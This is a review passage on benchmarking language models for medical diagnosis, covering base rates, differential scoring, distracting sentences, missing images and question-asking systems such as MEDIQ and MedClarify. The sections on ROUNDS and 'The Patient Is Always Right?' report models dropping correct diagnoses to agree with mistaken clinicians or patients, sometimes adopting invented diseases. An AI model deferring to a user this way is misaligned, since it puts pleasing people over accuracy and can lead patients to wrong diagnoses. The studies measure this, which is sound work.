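The right ranking of diagnoses also depends on how common each disease is in the group the patient comes from. Suppose a set of findings is 10 times as likely in a rare disease as in a common one, but the common disease is 100 times as frequent among a clinic's patients. By Bayes' rule, a clinic patient with those findings is still 100/10 = 10 times as likely to have the common disease. If a journal editor picks cases for a quiz and chooses the two diseases equally often, the rare disease is 10 times as likely given the same findings. A clinician and a quiz-taker who both reason correctly should therefore give different answers.

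Radiologists know this and tend to answer quizzes with rare diseases. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, tested whether telling models that the cases were from a quiz would have the same effect. They took 150 consecutive cases from the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*'s "Case of the Week" and gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the patient's history and the text of the image captions. The models had to name the most likely diagnosis and the next two. In one condition, the prompt added that these were quiz cases meant to teach specialists about rare diseases, and that common diseases were less likely to come up.

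| Model | First diagnosis correct, not told | First diagnosis correct, told | Correct diagnosis in top three, not told | Correct diagnosis in top three, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.3% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 53.3% |

All four figures rose, but only the increases in GPT-4o's top-three score and Claude's first-diagnosis score were statistically significant. In one case, Claude's first answer changed from lymphoma of the nose and sinuses to the correct diagnosis, Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare overgrowth of immune cells. In another case, the correct diagnosis was optic nerve damage from poor blood supply around the time of an operation. Both models listed it without the notice but got the case wrong with it. Asari and colleagues suggest that the models had moved away from a common kind of cause.

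The extra sentences state that common diseases are less likely, so the experiment shows that models can follow a hint about base rates, but not whether they would recognise a quiz case without one. Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones may recognise the style of a quiz case. Asari and colleagues also had no ordinary patients to test, so they couldn't measure how many common diagnoses the same hint would make the models miss in a clinic.

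This kind of selection also affects newer tests. DiagnosisArena excludes cases that language models solved easily. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also used 34 Case Challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which offer six candidate diagnoses. GPT-6 Sol got 28 of them right, while on average only 31% of readers' votes went to the correct option. The readers' expertise is unknown, and the final diagnoses are available online. Even without these problems, a large lead on cases that a journal chose for their difficulty wouldn't show that the model has a lead on the ordinary patients who make up most of a doctor's work.

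### Scoring the differential itself

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, known in North America as the Merck Manual. The newest models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from the second half of 2025, so stronger ones have since come out. Each case presented the patient's history, examination and test results in stages, with questions after each stage. Every model went through every case three times, for a total of 16,254 answers.

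The questions covered five areas: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. To combine them, Rao and colleagues created the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's accuracy in each area on one of five evenly spaced axes, join the points and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. Each pair of neighbouring axes forms a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so the calculation reduces to:

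PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Rao and colleagues intended the score to reward balanced ability, but it does this only weakly. A model with 90% accuracy in every area scores 0.81, while one with 100% in four areas and 50% in the fifth scores 0.80. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, with Grok 4 at the top. These scores look much worse than the overall accuracies of 81–90%, mainly because the formula multiplies accuracies together. The models rank almost identically on the two measures.

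The results for separate areas are more informative. Rao and colleagues also calculated a failure rate, the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. HealthDay reported that this rate was above 80% for differential diagnosis in every model and below 40% for final diagnosis.

Strict marking explains much of the first figure. The differential questions were "select all that apply", and an answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists six diagnoses and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all six right 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time, a failure rate of 82%. With partial credit, the models' accuracy on differentials was around 75%, according to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD. Partial credit also affects the results for final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the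 hospital group that led the study, says all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with failure rates of up to 40% unless the two figures come from different marking rules.

Marking doesn't explain the whole gap. In a statistical analysis that gave partial credit, accuracy was still 21 points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. Some of this difference is expected, because the differential comes early in a case and the final diagnosis comes after the test results. Doctors would probably find the differential harder too, but none took the test.

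Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model that lists one diagnosis too many fails just as one that lists only its top diagnosis does. The models also worked from the manual's printed options, so the test measured whether they could tell which listed diagnoses were still possible, not whether they could produce a differential. The results are also a baseline, because the researchers left optional reasoning settings off and a single medical student marked each answer.

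GPT-5 scored much better under another marking scheme. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave six models 30 unpublished cases based on real patients and asked for the three most probable diagnoses, without offering options. Physicians had drawn up a pool of plausible diagnoses for each case, and two raters gave a point for each answer in the pool. In English, GPT-5 averaged 2.40 points out of 3 and got 96.7% of final diagnoses right. It still did worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis, but it earned 80% of the available points, which is very different from an 80% failure rate. The scheme is lenient, though, because three plausible but harmless conditions earn full marks even if a dangerous one is missing.

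### Patient-written questions with three reference lists

Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, scored likely and dangerous diagnoses separately. They collected 2,697 messages in which patients had asked an online medical service what was wrong with them. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) then drew up reference lists for each message, and a diagnosis went on a list if at least two of the three put it there:

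- The plausible list has up to ten diagnoses that fit the message.
- The highly likely list has the leading candidates, usually one to three.
- The safety-critical list has plausible conditions that are dangerous or urgent enough for a doctor to consider ruling out.

A model's plausibility score is the share of its own diagnoses that are on the plausible list. Its coverage of each of the other two lists is the share of that list's diagnoses that it names. Suppose the safety-critical list for the man with chest pain contains a heart attack and a torn aorta, and the only highly likely diagnosis is reflux. The answer "reflux or a strained muscle" then scores 100% for plausibility and for coverage of the highly likely list, but 0% for coverage of the safety-critical list.

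| Source of the answers | Plausibility | Coverage of highly likely diagnoses | Coverage of safety-critical diagnoses | Average number of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 74.3% | 44.3% | 7.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 67.9% | 34.0% | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1% | 65.5% | 33.3% | 4.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 65.2% | 27.4% | 4.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% | 64.0% | 32.6% | 4.53 |
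| Physicians on the service | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 2.18 |

All five models named more diagnoses than the physicians did, which doesn't fit the idea that models settle on one answer too early. Their weakness was in the choice of diagnoses, since most of the dangerous conditions on the reference lists were missing from their answers. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to consider such conditions, its coverage improved, but its average list grew from 3.76 to 8.42 diagnoses. (This test used messages rewritten in neutral clinical language.)

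The physicians' low coverage doesn't prove they were worse at diagnosis. They were writing short replies to patients and may have considered conditions they didn't mention. Models wrote the reference lists, so the scoring may favour answers in the style of a model. The automatic matching also tended to reject near-equivalent names, which would make everyone's coverage look lower than it was.

Li and colleagues had a model rewrite each message like an exam question, as a short third-person case ending with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" GPT-5-mini's average list shrank from 7.48 diagnoses to 3.42, and its coverage of safety-critical conditions fell from 44.3% to 25.3%. Statements that the diagnosis was uncertain for lack of information appeared in 22.5% of its answers, down from 94.6%. The rewriting also removed worried language and other requests, so the final question may explain only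 part of these changes. Still, a model that appears overconfident in an exam may express more doubt when a patient asks.

### The case for a single answer key

A biopsy, an operation or months of follow-up can often confirm a patient's final diagnosis, and everyone can then mark answers against the same fact. But no test result can show what the correct differential was on the first day.

In Li and colleagues' own check, two clinicians independently edited the reference lists for 50 messages and often disagreed. At least one wanted to remove something from the plausible list in 46% of cases, but both did in only 6%. At least one wanted to add something in 66% of cases, but both did in only 18%. At least one found a safety-critical condition missing in 56% of cases, but both did in only 20%. Many of the messages were vague, which probably made the disagreement worse, but doctors often start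 with vague information too.

The physicians in Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues' study agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.97 between their total scores, but they were marking answers against a list that others had already settled. Their agreement shows that raters can apply a fixed differential consistently, though two groups of doctors might still write different ones.

Using a single correct answer is therefore reasonable, and researchers can still account for uncertainty. The Brier score needs only one known diagnosis per patient, and it rewards accurate probabilities. If a diagnosis is correct with probability *p* and a model states confidence *c*, its expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest (best) when c = p. Over many patients like the man with chest pain, a model would do best by giving reflux 50% and a heart attack 15%, even though each patient has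 only one final diagnosis.

Cases that doctors never manage to diagnose still have no correct answer to score against, so they are left out of the test. The Brier score also penalizes overconfidence about reflux as much as overconfidence about a heart attack. Researchers could give dangerous conditions more weight, but doctors would then have to agree on how much worse one mistake is than another.

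## Irrelevant and misleading information

The writer of an exam question knows the answer and chooses which facts about the patient to include, while a doctor has to work out which facts matter without knowing the answer. A model that does well on tidy vignettes may do worse when a case contains irrelevant details or other people's mistaken opinions, or when information is missing. Researchers test this by deleting sentences from exam questions, adding sentences, or suggesting a wrong diagnosis.

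### Vignettes, patients and hospital records

The MedQA vignette describes the man with painful urination in a few orderly sentences. In a clinic, he might start with his diabetes because it worries him, describe the burning twice in different words, and leave out the trip to Cancun until the doctor asks about travel. He would not say he had no tenderness over the kidneys. *The Patient Is Always Right?* rewrites exam cases in the first person but acknowledges that they still contain medical terms and detail a layperson would be very unlikely to give.

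Hospital staff also copy the same history from note to note, old illnesses stay on the problem list, and one doctor's guess can reappear later as an established diagnosis. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* that software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes may add more clutter.

Exam vignettes also contain irrelevant details, such as the man's diabetes and his mother's arthritis. But the question writers choose these details, often to make a particular wrong answer tempting, and include only a few.

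### Labelling each sentence's relevance

Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *MedPAIR*, asked 36 physician trainees, mostly advanced medical students, to label exam questions sentence by sentence. The questions came from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, MedBullets, MedXpertQA and a medical part of MMLU. Each trainee first answered the question, then gave every sentence in the vignette one of three labels:

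- High relevance: the reader needs this information to answer correctly.
- Low relevance: the sentence gives context or helps to rule out alternatives, but the reader could manage without it.
- Irrelevant: the sentence has no bearing on the answer.

The researchers used only the labels of trainees who had answered correctly, which left 1,404 questions. In 1,300 of them (93%), at least one sentence was not highly relevant. Exam questions therefore normally contain dispensable material. A physician who reviewed the labels found that this material was often a medication, allergy, travel or smoking history, or a negative finding.

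Some of this material matters for differential diagnosis. In the chlamydia item, for example, the negative findings that count against syphilis and lupus would probably get the "low relevance" label under the study's instructions, because they only rule out alternatives.

Hao and colleagues compared the trainees' choices with those of four models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o labelled the sentences itself. For the other three, a program called ContextCite estimated how much each sentence contributed to the model's answer. If the trainees marked ten sentences as highly relevant, the researchers took the model's top ten and measured the overlap. Agreement ranged from 44.9% for Qwen-72B to 65.9% for Llama-70B, with GPT-4o at 47.7%. If half of a vignette's sentences were highly relevant, a random choice of the same number would agree 50% of the time on average, so these figures are less informative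 than they look.

The researchers then deleted every sentence that the trainees had not marked as highly relevant. GPT-4o's reported accuracy rose from 39.3% to 73.0%, and the trainees' own accuracy rose from 48.3% to 67.2%. However, the figures before and after the deletions seem to cover different questions. GPT-4o's 39.3% matches the average of its scores on the four datasets, weighted by each dataset's share of the full pool of about 4,050 questions, while the trainees' 48.3% matches the 2,000 questions sampled from that pool. The later figures cover only questions that at least one trainee had answered correctly, which are easier. Qwen-14B is the only model whose two figures are consistent with the same 1,300 questions, and it gained about one point.

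Deleting the sentences also turned 2–7% of GPT-4o's correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the dataset, and 9–19% of Qwen-14B's. Hao and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on irrelevant information. The deleted sentences may instead have contained the finding that ruled out a rival diagnosis. MedPAIR is therefore better evidence of what vignettes contain than of how much the extra material lowers models' accuracy.

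### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Vishwanath and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the vignette of each MedQA question and left the rest of the question unchanged. They had GPT-4o write the sentence by taking a medical term from one of the question's wrong options and using it without any clinical meaning. Some sentences used the term as a joke or figure of speech, and others attached it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

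In one question, a 46-year-old man is drowsy, slurs his speech and smells of alcohol, but has little alcohol in his blood. The question includes an added sentence about a friend of his aunt who carries candy because she gets low blood sugar. GPT-4o cited the candy and answered hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). Any doctor would check a drowsy patient's blood sugar, but the friend's condition is not evidence that this patient's is low.

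Every model lost accuracy, by between 1.3% and 17.9%. The average falls were:

| Type of model | Joke or figure of speech | Detail about a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Open, general | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Open, medical | 10.0% | 9.0% |

Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less accuracy, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were among the most robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

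In another example, a boy with bloody urine jokes that a novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that such a virus doesn't usually cause urinary infections. The best defence of the models is that exam questions rarely contain pointless sentences, so looking for hints is a reasonable strategy. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from treating the case as an exam. But a model that learned this habit from exam questions could also apply it to a real patient's small talk. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show how much better doctors would do.

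In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on nine open models in October 2026 and found losses of 7 to 13 points. For a harder version, they had another model write up to eight sentences for every wrong option, then added to each question the sentence that most favoured a wrong answer over the right one. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of these questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the correct answer.

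| Model | Original MedQA | Vishwanath and colleagues' sentences | Harder sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

The last column is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the sentences for their power to mislead. Irrelevant sentences can also raise scores. Hong and colleagues tried some that pointed to the correct option, and four models averaged 78.5% with these sentences and about 65% when the researchers blocked the models' access to them.

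Identifying a distraction didn't always stop a model from using it. In one case, an aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and one of the wrong options is teardrop cells, a kind of misshapen blood cell. Llama 3.1 8B described the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells.

All nine models are small or medium-sized, so these results can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The 2025 results and a study of clutter in patient records both suggest that those models would lose less accuracy.

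### Old reports in a patient's record

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models a chest X-ray with accompanying text and asked whether the patient's chest was normal. They then added up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan. With five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. Weaker models' accuracy fell further, from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5 and from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model.

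The added reports were synthetic, and choosing between normal and abnormal is much simpler than making a differential diagnosis. Still, the reports resemble the irrelevant information in real cases more closely than a joke about DNA does, and they had little effect on the two strongest models' answers.

Contradictory text was much more damaging. When the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Replacing the X-ray instead lowered each model's accuracy by only one percentage point. Both models scored 83% from the text alone, so relying on it was reasonable. But a doctor looking at the X-ray might notice that it doesn't match the text, while the models usually answered according to the text.

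### Wrong advice from clinicians and neighbours

Real records often include another doctor's opinion, while exam vignettes usually leave it out. In ROUNDS, Fang and colleagues tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. The seven models first diagnosed each case without answer options. The researchers then suggested one of the original wrong options and asked the model to reconsider. They attributed the suggestion either to several experienced clinicians who had independently reviewed the case or to several neighbours without medical training. The suggestion included no new findings, and the models could abstain both before and after it.

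| Model | Accuracy without advice | After the neighbours' advice | After the clinicians' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

The same wrong diagnosis hurt every model's performance more when it came from clinicians. The gap between the two versions ranged from 4.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B to 38.2 points for Med42-70B. When a model gave up a correct diagnosis, it usually switched to a wrong one instead of abstaining. For GPT-5-mini, 88% of these wrong answers were the diagnosis the clinicians had suggested.

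The two versions also differed in how certain the advisers sounded and whether they claimed to have reviewed the case. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the advisers' description. Accuracy was 64.9% when they were described as clinicians and 71.8% when they were described as laypeople. This 7-point gap is about half of the original 14 points, so the other differences in wording probably explain some of the effect.

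Deferring to experienced clinicians is often sensible. Suppose a model gives disease X a probability of 60% and disease Y 10%, so the odds of Y against X are 1 to 6. Three clinicians then all say Y. If each names the true disease 70% of the time and any particular wrong one 10% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, their agreement is (0.7/0.1)³ = 343 times as likely when the patient has Y as when the patient has X. The odds become 343 to 6, or about 57 to 1 in favour of Y. If the clinicians always made the same mistakes, their advice would count as one opinion and the odds would be 7 to 6.

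The large drops in ROUNDS show that a model that diagnoses a case correctly from a clean vignette may get it wrong when the referral letter is mistaken. They don't prove that the models reasoned badly, especially those that got fewer than half the cases right on their own, because the clinicians were wrong every time by design and the models had no way to detect this.

Good advice improved accuracy. In another experiment, the models read about five clinicians who disagreed, and accuracy rose with the number who supported the correct diagnosis. Naming both the correct and the wrong diagnosis, without any votes, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 82.9%, ten percentage points above its score without advice. As with answer options, the model was better at recognising the right diagnosis than at producing it.

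Fang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, on 50 cases. It got 84% right without advice, 76% after the neighbours' advice and 68% after the clinicians' advice. The drop from 84% to 68% is only eight cases, but it suggests that stronger models are affected too.

### A patient with a mistaken belief

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) tests sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Its 1,391 cases come from MedQA and DiagnosisArena. The patient is another language model, and each conversation goes as follows:

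1. The model under test reads the case in the first person and lists its five likeliest diagnoses.
2. The patient expresses a belief about what is wrong, without adding any symptoms.
3. The model revises its list, and the patient pushes back twice more.

The study varies how far the patient's belief is from the truth and how the patient argues for it. The patient may believe in the correct diagnosis, one of the original distractors, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". One type of patient cites websites, another cites other AI systems, a third fears a serious diagnosis, and a fourth claims to have a rare disease that doctors keep dismissing.

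Across nine models, the patient's wrong belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was one of the original distractors. The patient who claimed a rare disease was the most persuasive, at 43.0%. The models differed widely:

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient suggested a distractor | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
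| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

The model often moved to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the distractor in only 15.7% of conversations, so most of its changes were to a third diagnosis. When a patient expressed doubt without naming any disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations on average. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the objection itself.

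Loss of accuracy is a better measure of the damage than how often models change their diagnoses, because changing a wrong diagnosis is harmless. On the MedQA cases, models lost between 11.3 and 31.9 points of accuracy when the patient suggested a distractor. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the results might be different with reasoning on.

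In ROUNDS, the neighbours' opinion hardly affected GPT-5-mini. The patient may be harder to resist because they repeat the claim, argue for it and have a personal stake in the answer. A model shouldn't ignore patients, who sometimes know things a doctor doesn't, but these patients offered no new findings, and an invented disease can't be the right diagnosis.

MedGemma 27B was swayed less by patients than its general base model, Gemma 3 27B, but its score fell 36 points in ROUNDS when it was given the clinicians' advice. Medical training may make a model more willing to trust doctors than patients, but ROUNDS did not test the general model for comparison.

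### Questions that lost their images

A text-only exam question can also contain too little information. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, had medical students check questions from several datasets. The students rejected a MedQA item about a 60-year-old man with a rash that steroids had not helped, because they judged that the diagnosis depended on a missing photograph. The vignette describes scaly patches, plaques and widespread red skin, followed by the words "image shown", but MedQA contains no image. The question asks for the type of tumour, and the correct option is one arising from T cells (a type of immune cell) in the skin.

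A test-taker could probably still answer this question. Scaly patches, plaques and widespread redness are typical of T-cell lymphoma of the skin, and the other options describe tumours that don't usually look like this. As in the JAMA cases without their images, the writer has already described the visible findings in the text.

This doesn't work for other items. In another MedQA question, an elderly man with heart failure takes a drug whose effect on the heart is shown as a dashed line on a graph. The test-taker has to say how the drug works, and several of the options describe drugs used for heart failure. Without the graph, the test-taker has no good way to choose between them. Shao and colleagues still present this question as an example of four-step reasoning. Warner and colleagues found another MedQA question that can't be answered without its missing ECG.

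Missing information doesn't always change the answer, so *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a two-step check. Reviewers first said whether a MedQA question referred to something that wasn't included, and then whether having it would change their answer. They did this before seeing the answer key, because knowing the correct answer could have made the missing material seem unnecessary.

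Questions with a possible missing image probably have little effect on overall scores. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 MedQA questions in total, so it correctly answered at least 68 of the 108 that Freyer and colleagues flagged for this problem. The text may have been enough to answer many of them. The model may also have used clues in the options or remembered the question. Restrepo and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models scored well on medical image questions without receiving the images, and made up descriptions of them.

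## Gathering information by questions and tests

Much of diagnosis consists of deciding what to find out next, such as whether to order an ECG. Test-takers can't request missing information, and a complete vignette removes the need to, because somebody has already asked the questions and run the tests. To measure this skill, researchers hide most of a case and let the model ask for the rest. Models did poorly on an early test of this kind in 2024, but some later systems do well.

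### Choices already made in a vignette

In a MedQA case about a man with painful urination, the test-taker learns without asking that he had unprotected sex in Cancun. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, so a doctor who asked only about sex with her might never find out.

The choice of facts in a question is also a clue. Question writers have room for only a few findings, so mentioning that a patient has no kidney pain suggests that a kidney infection is worth considering. In practice, a doctor has to think of a disease before asking about it. Scores also don't reflect unnecessary testing, since a model that would order every available scan gets the same mark as one that would need only two questions and a urine test.

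Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, says in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that AI has become very good at multiple-choice tests, but "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." King was presenting Microsoft's own alternative, but his point applies to any benchmark that provides the whole case.

### The value of a question

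A question is useful if its possible answers would change the probabilities of the diagnoses. One way to measure this is the expected fall in entropy, which is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely:

Value = H(before) − Σ P(r) × H(after r), summed over the possible results *r*

Suppose a patient has either disease A, with probability 0.6, or disease B, with probability 0.4. A test is positive in 90% of people with A and 20% of people with B. It will therefore be positive with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and Bayes' rule gives the rest:

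| | Chance of this result | Probability of A | Probability of B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| Positive result | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.55 bits |
| Negative result | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.63 bits |

The expected entropy after the test is 0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.63 = 0.58 bits, so the test reduces entropy by about 0.39 bits on average. A test that is positive in 70% of people with each disease provides no information, because the probability of A stays at 0.6 whatever the result.

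The value of a test depends on which diagnoses the doctor is considering. If a test is usually positive, and equally often, in two diseases, it can't help the doctor choose between them. It becomes useful if the doctor is also considering a third disease in which it is usually negative. A doctor who never thinks of the third disease has no reason to order the test, so asking good questions depends on having a good differential.

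However, entropy does not measure how dangerous a disease is. In the earlier fictional case of chest pain, reflux had a probability of 50%, so a perfect test for it would be worth 1 bit. A perfect test for a torn aorta, at 1%, would be worth only 0.08 bits, although missing a torn aorta does far more harm. A full account of a test's value would include that harm and subtract the test's price, its risks and the delay it causes.

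### Hiding parts of MedQA cases

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, turned MedQA questions into consultations. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, all now several generations old. A consultation goes as follows:

1. The model playing the doctor sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, together with the exam question and its answer options.
2. It either asks the patient a question or chooses an option.
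3. A second model plays the patient. It has the full record, split into single facts, and replies with the facts that bear on the question.
4. The doctor model adds the reply to what it knows and decides again whether to ask or answer.

In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the task is to choose the best treatment. Based on these symptoms alone, a sleeping pill such as zolpidem, one of the options, looks reasonable. The hidden part of the record includes hopelessness, irritability, poor concentration and weight loss, which point to depression.

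When the prompt did not offer the chance to ask questions, the models always answered and never asked for more. When it did, they still answered most cases immediately. Their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer from the same opening information. The table shows two of the models. The CRAFT-MD rows cover 140 dermatology cases that the researchers converted in the same way:

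| Model and cases | Options only | Opening information | Opening information, allowed to ask | Best questioning method | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, MedQA | 46.3% | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 36.7% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, CRAFT-MD | 52.9% | 60.7% | 62.1% | 72.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5, CRAFT-MD | 29.3% | 53.6% | 45.0% | 59.3% | 82.1% |

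Llama 3 70B, however, did slightly better on the dermatology cases when it could ask questions, and GPT-4 did better on both sets.

To find out why asking questions could lower accuracy, Li and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's conversations on MedQA. The model often repeated questions or asked about things that weren't in the record. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote each conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points and ended 2.3 points above the score without questions. The model had therefore gathered some useful facts, but it used them badly when they were scattered through a dialogue.

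Some of the unanswerable questions may have been good ones. An exam vignette contains only the details its writer included, so a doctor model gets no information when it asks a sensible question the writer didn't anticipate, even though a real patient could usually answer it.

The best questioning method had the model rate its confidence on a five-point scale before each turn and explain the rating in writing. The model did this three times and asked another question if the average rating was too low. For GPT-3.5 on MedQA, this recovered about half of the accuracy lost by hiding the case. For Llama 3 70B, it recovered only 2.4 of the 26.2 points lost.

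Those figures affect what a MedQA score can predict. Llama 3 70B led GPT-3.5 by 29 points when both were given the full case, but by 11 when they had to gather the facts themselves, even with the best method. Most of its advantage therefore depended on being given the patient's information.

The dermatology cases come from CRAFT-MD, a framework for testing models in simulated conversations with patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier version of that work also found that models playing the doctor failed to get complete information from the patient. Results on the converted cases are consistent with this finding. Llama 3 70B answered 82.1% correctly from the full vignette and at best 72.1% through conversation, though with only 140 cases each figure could easily be several points off.

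The model had the answer options throughout all of these consultations, which may have helped it decide what to ask. For example, syphilis on the list could prompt a question about sores. MedQA also includes many questions about treatment, so the results cover more than diagnosis.

### Choosing the most informative question

A model can ask plenty of questions and still ask the wrong ones. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that tries to choose questions by the value calculation above. It does not see any answer options. Each turn has four steps:

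1. A language model names five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes one question to separate the leading diagnosis from each of its rivals, and another to look for diseases that aren't on the list.
3. For each question, it imagines a "yes" and a "no", and produces a new list of diagnoses for both. The system scores the question from these lists and asks the one with the highest score.
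4. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after the patient answers.

The system stops after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead. The score has three parts:

Score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × divergence + 0.15 × breadth

Divergence is high when answers of "yes" and "no" to a question would point to unrelated diseases, such as a digestive disorder and a complication of pregnancy. Breadth rewards questions that leave several diagnoses open, to discourage the system from settling on one too early.

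The information gain differs from the standard formula only in giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. This makes little difference in the earlier example, where the value changes from 0.39 to 0.38 bits. But it greatly overvalues a question about a finding that occurs in 5% of people with B and never in people with A. A "yes" would prove B, but only 2% of patients would say yes, so the question is worth about 0.03 bits. Equal weights raise its value to 0.49 bits, which ranks it above the much more useful test in the earlier example. The other two parts of the score might reverse this choice, but they aren't guaranteed to.

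Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MEDIQ and the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Another model played the patient, and an LLM judge marked the free-text diagnoses. In the hardest version, the system began with only the patient's age, sex and main symptom. They compared it with a simpler system that also asked up to ten questions but did not score them:

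| Cases | Questions without scoring | MedClarify |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| MEDIQ | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| MedQA | 44.3% | 48.4% |

These results are for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. With GPT-5.1, from late 2025, the gain on the MEDIQ cases was smaller, from 48.1% to 50.4%.

In one example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The simpler system asked about palpitations, swollen legs and pain in the left arm, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol recently, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas).

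MedClarify's main result is a 26.9-point gain in accuracy over answering immediately from the opening information. The simpler system gained about 21 points just by asking questions, so MedClarify's way of choosing questions and updating its probabilities added only 5.7. Hiding the facts had lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by about 29 points, so MedClarify recovered nearly all of that loss.

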